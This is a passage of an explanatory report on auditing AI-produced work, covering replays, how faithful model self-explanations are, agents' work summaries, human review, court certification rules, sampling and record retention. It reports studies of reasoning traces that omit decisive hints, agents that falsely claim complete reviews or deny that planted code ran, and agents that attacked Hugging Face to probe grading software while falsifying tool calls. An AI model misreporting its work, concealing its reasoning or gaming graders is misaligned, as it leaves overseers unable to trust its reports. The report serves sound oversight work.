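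Few banks need to prove which model produced a quarterly report, because an inspector can check the figures against the ledger regardless. Proof is more useful when the bank and its vendor disagree about who caused an error, or when regulators have approved one model and want to confirm that the bank used it.

### What a replay shows about the bank's sentence

Suppose the bank archived an open model, ran it in a repeatable mode and kept a full run record. The inspector replays the run and gets the saved first draft, word for word. She has good evidence that the draft came from this model and this input, and that nobody added the percentages by hand.

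An exact replay also lets her find which part of the input a figure came from. If the input contained both the ledger result and an old draft with the same 3.8%, she can run the model again twice, once without the draft and once with the draft restored and the overdue total changed from 76 to 80 million. If the sentence stays the same in the first run and changes to 4.0% in the second, the figure came from the ledger. She should try several such changes, because even an irrelevant change to the input can alter the wording.

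A replay also reproduces any mistakes in the original run. If the ledger extract dated from before the end of the quarter and showed 72 million overdue, the model would generate 3.6% again, and repeating the replay would add no evidence that the figure was right. A match also doesn't show that the recorded input is genuine. If someone had changed the saved query result from 76 to 72 million to cover up a wrong 3.6%, a replay on the altered record would probably give 3.6% and make the forgery look authentic.

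If the replay gives different words, the inspector learns even less. The wording may differ because the server was busier in October, or because an update changed the order of additions. If the replay gives 3.6% where the report has 3.8%, she knows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which. She has to divide 76 million by 2,000 million to find out.

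## What the model says about its own work

A replay can show that a model generates the same sentence again, but not why. The quickest way to find out seems to be to ask the model or read what it has already written about the task. This account can be an explanation requested later, a reasoning trace generated before the answer, or an agent's final summary of its actions. All three are generated text, but an auditor can check some more easily than others.

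### Faithful and plausible accounts

A model's account of its work is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating faithfulness from other properties, such as plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Someone who judges explanations by reading them measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for grading faithfulness by degree instead of yes or no, because complete faithfulness may be an unrealistic standard. Grading is useful to auditors too. For example, if a figure came from both the ledger and an old draft, an explanation that mentions only the ledger is partly faithful.

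An unfaithful account can still contain true statements. The bank's run record shows that the analyst replaced the model's "driven by weakness in commercial property" with "mainly in commercial property". If an inspector later shows the model the published sentence and asks why it wrote "mainly", it may well generate a sensible reason, such as that the sector accounted for 9 million of the 14 million increase. The arithmetic is right, but the account is unfaithful because the analyst chose the word, not the model.

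### An explanation on request

A model retains nothing from a run, so unlike a person, it can't try to remember why it wrote a sentence. When someone asks, the software sends the model the question, perhaps with the saved conversation, and the model generates a likely answer. Processing the old conversation again recreates many of the internal values from the first run, so the explanation could be accurate. But the answer may not depend on those values, and if the vendor has since replaced the model, the explanation comes from a different one.

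The model tested in *Did the Model Use That?* credited 98% of the passages that influenced its answers, but also 65% of those that didn't. For this kind of question, a denial is therefore much better evidence than a confirmation. Suppose a passage influenced the answer in 100 cases out of 200. At those rates, the model would credit the passage in 163 cases and be right in 98, so a "yes" raises the probability that the passage mattered only from 50% to 60%. It would deny using the passage in 37 cases and be right in 35, or 95%.

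### A trace written before the answer

A reasoning trace is more promising than an explanation written after the answer, because the model generates the answer from text that includes the trace, so the trace can influence it. But the answer may also depend on things the trace leaves out.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early experiments on whether a model's reasoning trace reflects how it reached its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model could take its answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and generate a trace that justified it on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted errors into them and found that models could still reach the right answer, so in those cases the steps in the trace can't have been essential to it.

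In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length disclose what influenced their answers. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so length is not a sign of fuller disclosure. These models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from writing a risk report, but the experiment shows that a detailed trace can omit what decided the answer.

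Unfaithful reasoning can also be detected without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary prompts and looked for contradictions. For instance, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better than others but weren't perfect.

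A newer study, *Lie to Me* (2026), counted keywords and found that models often acknowledged a hint in the trace but not in the answer. Keyword counts are crude, since a model can mention a professor in its trace without relying on him. If the pattern holds, an auditor who has only the finished answer is missing acknowledgments that the model generated but the software discarded.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), who remarked that existing tests of faithfulness can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, rather than how the model works inside. Although a failed test is good evidence against a trace, a passed test shows only that the trace didn't omit one particular influence.

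Traces from newer models may also be less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that others are less able to detect misbehaviour by watching it reason and act.

### An agent's summary of its actions

Although nobody can look up why a model chose a word, an agent's log of tool calls usually shows whether it opened a file. An auditor can therefore check the agent's summary against the log, claim by claim. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a final report as unfaithful if it leads the user to believe the agent completed a task when the log shows it didn't. This definition requires no evidence that the agent meant to deceive, and an agent that fails and reports the failure counts as faithful.

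Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve models on five review tasks, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's input, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped the review. The test was lenient, because a file counted as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even so, in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%) the agent left at least one file unopened. An AI judge, which received the list of unopened files, then sorted the reports from those incomplete runs:

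| Model | Incomplete reviews | Report admitted the gap | Report didn't mention it | Report claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
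| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Overall, four in five of these reports were misleading. In a follow-up, six of the models had to share the work with subagents. Their agents opened more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete still contained no warning.

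Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened everything. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but a reader of their reports would at least know to look further. These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, so some of the differences may come from the tasks.

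The rates don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, much as it can reward convincing answers, but they didn't test this.

### False reports in ordinary use

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports from real sessions between programmers and agents with the records that preceded each report. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

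In these examples, the agent usually did real work but overstated the result, and few of its reports were pure invention. In one session, the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place. In another, it reported that a corrected program was running and healthy, when the healthy program was the older version. Checking only whether the tests had passed, or whether the program was healthy, would not have revealed either error.

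Yang and colleagues also collected 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Others misreported a count or a check, credited work to the wrong version, or gave a technical cause that the evidence didn't establish. Resolving the problem typically took three more messages after the challenge. The collection includes only errors that users noticed, so the mix may differ among errors that nobody challenged.

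Leaving things out is even more common. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions from the same public collection that Yang and colleagues used. On average, an agent's final message referred to about one in eleven of its actions. A model given only that message and asked to reconstruct the types of action in the log recovered roughly a fifth of them. This isn't misconduct, since summaries are supposed to leave things out, but a bank that saved only the summary would lose nearly all the detail. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what the agent did.

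Both teams used AI models to compare reports with logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich read 99 claims themselves and judged 63 unsupported, but their model had accepted 37 of those. They therefore drew no conclusions about how often reports were false. The detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. An auditor could use such a detector to decide which claims to check first, provided that it points to the log entries behind each alarm and she reads them.

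The log should come from outside the agent's working area. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested how agents handled a planted security problem. Thirteen final reports mentioned the problem, but three of those denied that the planted code had run, when independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. The files left at the end were also unreliable evidence, because some agents had deleted or overwritten the marker left by the code.

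### Should the record include reasoning traces?

Bindschaedler and colleagues left reasoning traces out of the Agent Flight Recorder partly because traces differ between vendors and versions. Traces can also expose private or proprietary material, and a vendor's contract may forbid customers from logging them.

Often there is little to log. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained a reasoning trace, and the typical entry was 40 characters long, which suggests that the software saved summaries instead of the full text. Future models may leave even less. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared OpenAI's use of "looped Transformers" in Astra would set a precedent. A looped model passes its internal values through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without producing text. The experts worried less about Astra than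 about later models, whose reasoning might become completely unreadable.

These are good reasons not to build an audit record around traces. But traces can suggest why an agent acted, which a list of actions often can't. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks an incident investigation should establish how an agent's reasoning developed, among other things. METR had a chance to try this after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

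*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and full, unsummarised reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. They concluded that the agents seemed motivated mainly by learning how their test's grading software worked, and less by stealing the answers. The actions alone would not have shown this, since an agent might look in the same places for either purpose.

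Wijk and colleagues acknowledged how uncertain this was. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. In one analysis, they classified the motives of 100 attackers, tagging 97 as interested in the grading software and 89 as interested in solutions. They judged the grading software to be the main motive for around 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. They also noticed that the reading agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and couldn't rule out that the readers had lied.

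The traces also helped expose weaknesses in the log of actions. At least 96 of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests, and the reasoning next to them sometimes described the falsification openly. Here the model's own text was more informative than the log. But the investigators found only rare and weak signs in the traces that agents wanted to hide from people, and given the results of the experiments with hints, the scarcity of such signs is weak evidence that the agents had no such aim.

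Traces therefore seem most useful for investigating why something went wrong, and less useful for establishing what happened. An organisation that is allowed to log them could store them in a separate field, marked as generated text, so that nobody later mistakes them for a record of events.

### From the account to the record

A workable rule is to use a self-account to decide where to look, then confirm each claim from something the model did not write. Suppose the bank's system had produced the following accounts of the paragraph on overdue loans, all invented:

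| Self-account | Where the inspector looks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace: "The earlier draft also has 3.8%, which agrees." | The saved copies of retrieved documents | An old draft that nobody at the bank had mentioned. The ledger result still gives 3.8% |
| Agent's summary: "I checked the overdue share in every loan category." | The log of tool calls | One query, covering only the total and commercial property |
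| Later explanation: "The 76 million excludes loans we have written off." | The text of the query | No such exclusion, so she has to check whether the credit policy requires one |

Two of the three accounts are false, but all three are useful. The last one leads her to a possible error in the figure that she might not have thought to look for. If she had accepted that account as an answer, she would have stopped investigating.

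The rule doesn't work in reverse. If the trace had never mentioned the old draft, she still couldn't conclude that the model had ignored it. She would have to check whether the saved input included the draft, and then perhaps replay the run without it.

Nothing outside the model can confirm some of its claims about its own work. If the model's explanation is that it left out the word "sharply" to avoid alarming readers, an auditor can check whether the standing instructions asked for a reassuring tone. If they didn't, and no other record bears on the choice, she can report that the model generated this explanation, but not that it is the reason.

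## Human review and the evidence it leaves

Organisations usually rely on a person to catch what a model gets wrong. The bank's run record shows that the head of credit risk approved the report at 16:20 on 15 October, but not whether he compared any figure with the ledger or just read the text and found it convincing. An inspector can rerun a query but not his review, so she depends on whatever evidence the review left.

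### Why reviewers accept wrong output

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a figure of 3.6% when the ledger shows 3.8%. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a large sale of overdue loans that is missing from the report.

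In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged, with AI advice, whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgment to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38. The paper reports this as a bias rate of 7%, or 38 out of 560. But that denominator includes assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so experts must have abandoned correct judgments at a higher rate when the AI contradicted them and was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

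*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions without help. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and rated whether each source supported it before deciding whether to change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right ones changed to wrong ones. Those 23 are only 3% of all 736 decisions. The rate when CORA was wrong is more useful, and in those cases doctors who had been right gave up their answer 17 times out of 48, or 35%.

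What the doctors thought of the sources made a large difference:

| Situation | Doctor saw support in a cited source | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations that seemed to fit were therefore associated with both good and bad corrections. The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the doctors rated the support themselves rather than having it randomly assigned by the researchers. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. No one saw CORA's answers without the sources, so the study can't show whether the links themselves made the doctors more accurate or more trusting.

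### What makes checking more likely

Other research suggests that links help when they make checking easy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Similarly, in an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A link to three lines of a credit policy should therefore help more than a link to the whole policy, though nobody seems to have tested this on reports like the bank's.

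Explanations that don't make checking easier have a worse record. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect. It also describes a trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. There is even less evidence about logs, because their developers tested the software and not the people using it.

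Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. At the bank, the reviewer could look up the overdue total and type in the percentage before the software showed the sentence. This takes longer than reading 3.8% and approving it, but it leaves a number that an inspector can look at later.

### What a signature proves

A signature shows that someone accepted responsibility for a text. This is useful because a person who can lose money or a licence has a reason to be careful. But the signature doesn't show that the person checked anything, and if they later say they did, that adds little evidence.

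Two lawyers in the Colorado defamation case *Coomer v. Lindell* filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. They told the court they had filed an earlier version by mistake and had thoroughly checked the citations in the final one. The judge found similar errors in the final version, including cases that didn't exist, as Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Attorneys For Submitting Brief With AI-Generated False Citations* reports. Each lawyer had to pay $3,000.

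After the trial, one of the lawyers filed another brief. It twice cited a district court decision as an appeal court ruling, for a principle the decision doesn't support. He said that he had checked the citations and had used no AI except the legal database Westlaw. The judge doubted that human error alone explained the mistake and imposed a second sanction, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026). The lawyer may well have checked the brief but done it badly. With no record of the check, the court could only infer its quality from the remaining errors.

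A misunderstanding can leave AI output unchecked even when nobody lies. In the California appeal *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a lawyer added quotations from an AI tool to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. According to extracts published in the magazine Reason, the court fined him $1,500 and held that having the paralegal check the quotations would have been inadequate even if she had done it, because he never meant to read the cases himself. If they had kept a list of the quotations with a space for the checker's name, the blank spaces would have revealed the missed check.

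### Draft One's absurd sentences

Police officers who use Draft One, the software that drafts reports from body-camera audio, have to sign a statement before they copy or submit a report. In Axon's default wording, the officer affirms that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection" of the events. Because the statement refers to memory, an officer can sign it honestly without playing the recording. Some officers may be unable to play it. According to Axon's guide, people in a newly created user role can't view video or hear audio by default, but they can still read transcripts and generate drafts from them.

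Agencies that want more than a signature can turn on two safeguards. One inserts obvious errors into the draft, and the officer can't copy the full draft or submit the report until the officer removes them. Axon's examples include an international spy network that turns out to be a group of trained squirrels and a game of rock-paper-scissors that decides the suspect's fate.

An officer can find the squirrels by skimming. Removing them shows that he looked at the places where the software inserted these errors, but he may not have compared any of the text with the recording. An officer who only skimmed would leave in "He admitted taking the phone", even if it were wrong, because nothing about it looks odd.

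A stricter test would plant plausible errors. Suppose the bank's software changes 20 correct figures in a long report and the reviewer finds 5 of them, along with 3 real errors. Her catch rate is 25%, so the report probably contained about 12 real errors, of which 9 remain. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The software also has to restore every figure she missed. If it failed to do this in a police report, a false but believable statement could end up before a court, which may be why Axon plants obvious errors involving squirrels instead.

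### A minimum number of changed words

The other safeguard requires the officer to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. An agency can have the software block reports that fall short or only show a warning. Axon's rules for what counts lead to some strange results. For a draft of 400 words and a threshold of 10%, the officer has to change 40:

| What the officer does | Words that count | Evidence that he checked a fact |
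|---|---|---|
| Moves a paragraph of 40 words to the end | 40 | None |
| Deletes the last 40 words | 40 | None |
| Removes the planted errors | 0 | None |
| Replaces a bracketed gap with 15 words of his own | 15 | Some, if he looked the detail up |
| Plays the whole recording, confirms every sentence and changes nothing | 0 | None, though he checked everything |

The setting thus rejects the most careful review in the table and accepts two that involve no checking. It may still help, since an officer who has to edit the text will probably read part of it, but it could also do harm, because an officer with an accurate draft has to change it to meet the count.

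Neither safeguard leaves an auditor much evidence. Axon's guide lists log entries for each request, signature and settings change, but none for how many words an officer changed or how long he took to find the planted errors. The auditor can tell from the settings history that a safeguard was on, and can measure the edits if the agency kept the original draft, which California now requires. In Axon's evidence system, an officer can copy a draft in pieces of up to 250 characters, and the software prompts him for a signature only after he has copied half of it.

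### A record of what someone checked

A better record lists each claim, the source the reviewer compared it with, what she found there, and the outcome. For the bank's sentence, with invented entries by a second analyst on 15 October, it might read:

| Claim | Compared with | What she found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue loans at 3.8% | Saved query result, third-quarter totals, 11:05 | 76 of 2,000 million, or 3.8% | Agrees |
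| "Mainly in commercial property" | Saved query result, both quarters, 11:12 | 9 of the 14 million increase, but 30 of the 76 million total | True of the increase only. Asked the author to clarify |
| "In the third quarter" | Date of the ledger extract, 11:16 | 10 October, after the quarter ended | Asked the data team, who confirmed at 11:40 that the figures are for 30 September |

She could have invented all of this without opening the ledger. But an inspector can repeat the check in any row in a minute or two, and most people would hesitate to make a specific false statement under their own name. The rows can also reveal a careless review, which a signature can't. If all the times in a record of 1,000 claims fall within the same ten minutes, nobody read the sources. If every result is "agrees", and earlier reports of the same kind had dozens of errors, the inspector has a reason to repeat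 more of the checks.

The record also shows which claims nobody checked. If a report makes 1,000 claims and the record has 600 rows, one for each checked claim, an inspector can start with the other 400. An inspector can't tell from a signature on the whole report which claims were checked.

### What courts ask lawyers to certify

Courts have mostly responded to invented citations by asking for more signatures, or for signatures that promise more. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which sits in Denver, published an amended Rule 46.5 in November 2026. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing there certifies that a human independently verified four things, as Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) sets out:

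- The cited authorities exist.
- The quotations and citations are accurate.
- Each authority supports the proposition it is cited for.
- The filing complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

If a certification proves false, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the filing, or decide the appeal against the party. The adopted rule applies whether or not a filing uses AI. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes it as a rule for filings that use AI, but that was the September proposal, which the court widened after public comments. The wider rule seems wise because nobody has to prove that a lawyer used a chatbot before the duty applies.

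Florida's amended Rule 2.515, which took effect on 15 June 2026, requires less. Each signer represents, among other things, that the legal authorities in the filing "exist and are accurately cited". The rule doesn't cover whether they support the argument, so it is unclear whether it applies to a real case that is correctly referenced but falsely described. The clause on citations is strict in one respect, though, because it isn't limited to the best of the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief", as the clause on the document's grounds is. Read literally, the rule means that a lawyer who sincerely believed an invented case was real has still made a false representation.

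The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) adopted the amendment mainly to replace differing local orders, and it barred lower courts from requiring disclosure or certification of AI use. Such orders remain in force elsewhere. A standing order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate. They must certify that the filer or another human reviewed any AI-drafted text for accuracy.

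As in *Leiske*, the difference between whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the claim mattered in *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, decided in September 2026. A man without a lawyer cited real cases with correct references but misdescribed what they held, in one instance stating the opposite of the actual outcome. The judge struck the affected objections and didn't let him file corrected ones, according to The National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies*.

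### Do these rules work?

An essay in The National Law Review argues that disclosure requirements "of all kinds are not working". American courts and opposing lawyers have caught over 1,500 cases of AI hallucination in three years, more than 650 of them in 2026. The requirements fail, according to the essay, because a disclosure certificate adds nothing to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which has long required lawyers to certify that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports their claims. Someone reckless enough to break that rule will sign another form just as readily, and the court learns of the violation only after the filing.

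The explanation is persuasive, but the numbers don't establish it. They combine courts with and without such rules, so they can't show how many false citations there would have been if no court had the rules. The trend is also disputed. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin himself sees a worldwide fall this year and attributes it to greater awareness and better models. An October count based on his database found no fall among American lawyers.

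Others agree that certificates add little and conclude that courts need no new rules. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeal court, dropped a proposed certificate in 2024 because it considered existing duties sufficient. In February 2026 it relied on those duties to fine a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify AI-assisted briefing and not being candid about it. The same month, the Tenth Circuit ordered a woman who represented herself to pay her opponent $1,000, and it didn't need its new rule to do so (Colorado Politics, *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations*, 2026).

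Courts can already punish false citations. A detailed rule may add a list of things to do before filing, and The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) supports one for that reason, while conceding that the effect is unproven. The article also points out that the Fifth Circuit's own notice reminding lawyers of their duties originally cited Rule 6, on bankruptcy appeals, instead of Rule 46, on the discipline of lawyers. Reading the cited rule would have exposed the mistake, which nobody has attributed to AI.

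For an auditor, all these certificates have the same weakness as any signature, because a judge who doubts one still has to look up the cases. The essay in The National Law Review makes a more useful proposal, that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite and that the court's software reject any citation without one. An invented case has no text to attach. A real case with a false description, like the one in the second *Coomer* brief, would still pass, but the other side would have the decision and could check the description at once.

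### More output than anyone can review

Checking every claim in a 1,000-claim report takes 50 hours at three minutes per claim. If AI lets the bank write twice as many reports but the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers can either check half of the claims or spend 90 seconds on each.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technical director announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. The director measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the program. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

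A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. The company came close to its target after ten months, when AI was writing around 90% of the pull requests. Meanwhile, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, more pull requests received automated reviews than human ones. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without a comment, so an auditor can see only who approved those changes and when.

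Developers didn't have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before, so there was no sign that quality suffered. The automated reviews may have caught the errors, or the human reviews may never have caught many. The errors may also not have come to light yet, since these measures count only faults that somebody noticed. A faulty program often fails visibly, unlike a wrong percentage in a risk report. He and colleagues studied a single company with unlimited access to AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them, so the exact figures won't carry over elsewhere. But reviewers will probably face similar pressure wherever writing speeds up and checking doesn't.

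### Checking a sample

When reviewers can't check everything, they can check a random sample thoroughly. Suppose the bank wants to show that fewer than 1% of its statements are false. If exactly 1% were false, the chance of drawing *n* statements without hitting a false one would be 0.99ⁿ. The bank needs that chance to be at most 5%:

> 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05  
> n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the bank therefore has to check 299 statements and find no errors. A rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean sample less than one time in twenty. At three minutes per statement, the check takes about 15 hours, however many reports the bank writes. If the plan allows for one error, the bank has to check 473 statements. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it has to check 2,995 and find no errors.

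This arithmetic assumes that the checker recognises every false statement in the sample. If she misses half of them, a clean sample of 299 only supports a rate below 2%. Reading a sample for plausibility provides very little evidence of accuracy, because false statements can also be plausible.

She also has to draw the statements at random from all the reports. Because errors cluster, she would learn much less from 300 statements in three whole reports than from 300 drawn from all of them. She also can't rely on last year's sample to judge this year's reports if the bank has changed its model since.

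Someone under pressure can also keep drawing samples until one contains no errors. At a true error rate of 1%, one sample of 299 has about a 5% chance of being clean, but a manager who draws 14 samples and files the best one has a 51% chance of a clean result. The bank should set the selection method before anyone sees the results, and keep a record of it with every sample drawn.

A random sample can estimate a report's overall error rate, but it can't show whether a statement outside the sample is correct. If one statement in a report of 1,000 could send someone to prison, a random sample of 299 will miss it about 70% of the time. Reviewers should check every statement that could have serious consequences and sample only the rest.

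### Asking for one case

An organisation can have all these records on paper and still be unable to find them. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes a test for this in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a proof drill, a team has to reconstruct one recent case from stored records within a set time, in a form that an independent reader can follow. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The file should contain:

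- what went in, what came out, what people changed and what happened next, all with times
- the model version, instructions and settings in force, and who approved them
- the main inputs behind the outcome, and where they came from
- who was responsible for the review, what they checked, and any changes made afterwards

Bouzoukas treats a missing file as a gap that the organisation should repair and test again, not as proof of wrongdoing. His essay is an argument without trial results, but the idea has a long history in cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse incidents because written plans often fail when someone tries to use them.

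The drill works best if someone outside the team picks the case at random and without warning, so the team can't prepare for it. A single drill proves little. If the records are incomplete for a fifth of all cases, one drill still has an 80% chance of succeeding, but the chance that twelve monthly drills all succeed is only 7%. A complete file can still contain false statements, so the examiner should also check a few of its claims.

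Suppose the examiner picks the bank's sentence on overdue loans a month after the report came out. The bank can hand over the input, the model version, the ledger result and the analyst's edit within minutes. But when she asks what the head of credit risk checked before he approved the text, the bank has only his name, a time and a hash. He may still remember which figures he looked at, though he would probably have forgotten by a real inspection two years later. The bank can add a list of checks to its approval form before the next quarter.

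## How long records are kept and who may see them

A month after publication, an examiner can still get most of the run record behind the bank's sentence on overdue loans. Two years later, the bank may have deleted the record, perhaps because privacy law required it to, or it may still have the record but refuse to hand it over.

Several laws and standards require organisations to keep records of this general kind, for very different periods:

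| Rule | Who must keep it | What | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under their control | As long as suits the system's purpose, at least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical documentation of the system | Ten years after it goes on the market |
| AS 1215 (US company audits) | Audit firm | Working papers | Seven years after the audit report's release |
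| 21 CFR Part 11 (US medicines) | Company with electronic records that drug rules require | Audit trail of entries, changes and deletions | At least as long as the record itself |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | Sponsor and investigator | The trial's master file | 25 years after the trial ends |

Under the AI Act, the provider develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. The provider must keep documents about the system's design for twenty times as long as the minimum period for keeping logs of what the system did.

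### Six months of logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its operation. Under the 2026 amendment, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

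The article lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. They need not record the input when a search finds no match, so nobody could use the required logs to check for a missed match.

Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident or detailed enough to reconstruct an individual output. Read literally, it might allow a hiring system to log errors, version changes and alerts without saving what the system wrote about individual applicants.

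A guide by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), comes much closer to a run record. Among common log contents, it lists the model version and settings, the input and its source, the output, and the user. But the guide isn't binding, and it lets each organisation decide which events to record.

The Act also doesn't cover most of the documents discussed so far. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the areas that count as high-risk from December 2027, including recruitment, education, law enforcement and assessments of creditworthiness. A bank's quarterly risk report doesn't fall under any of them. The rules also don't cover a system that was on the market before its deadline unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

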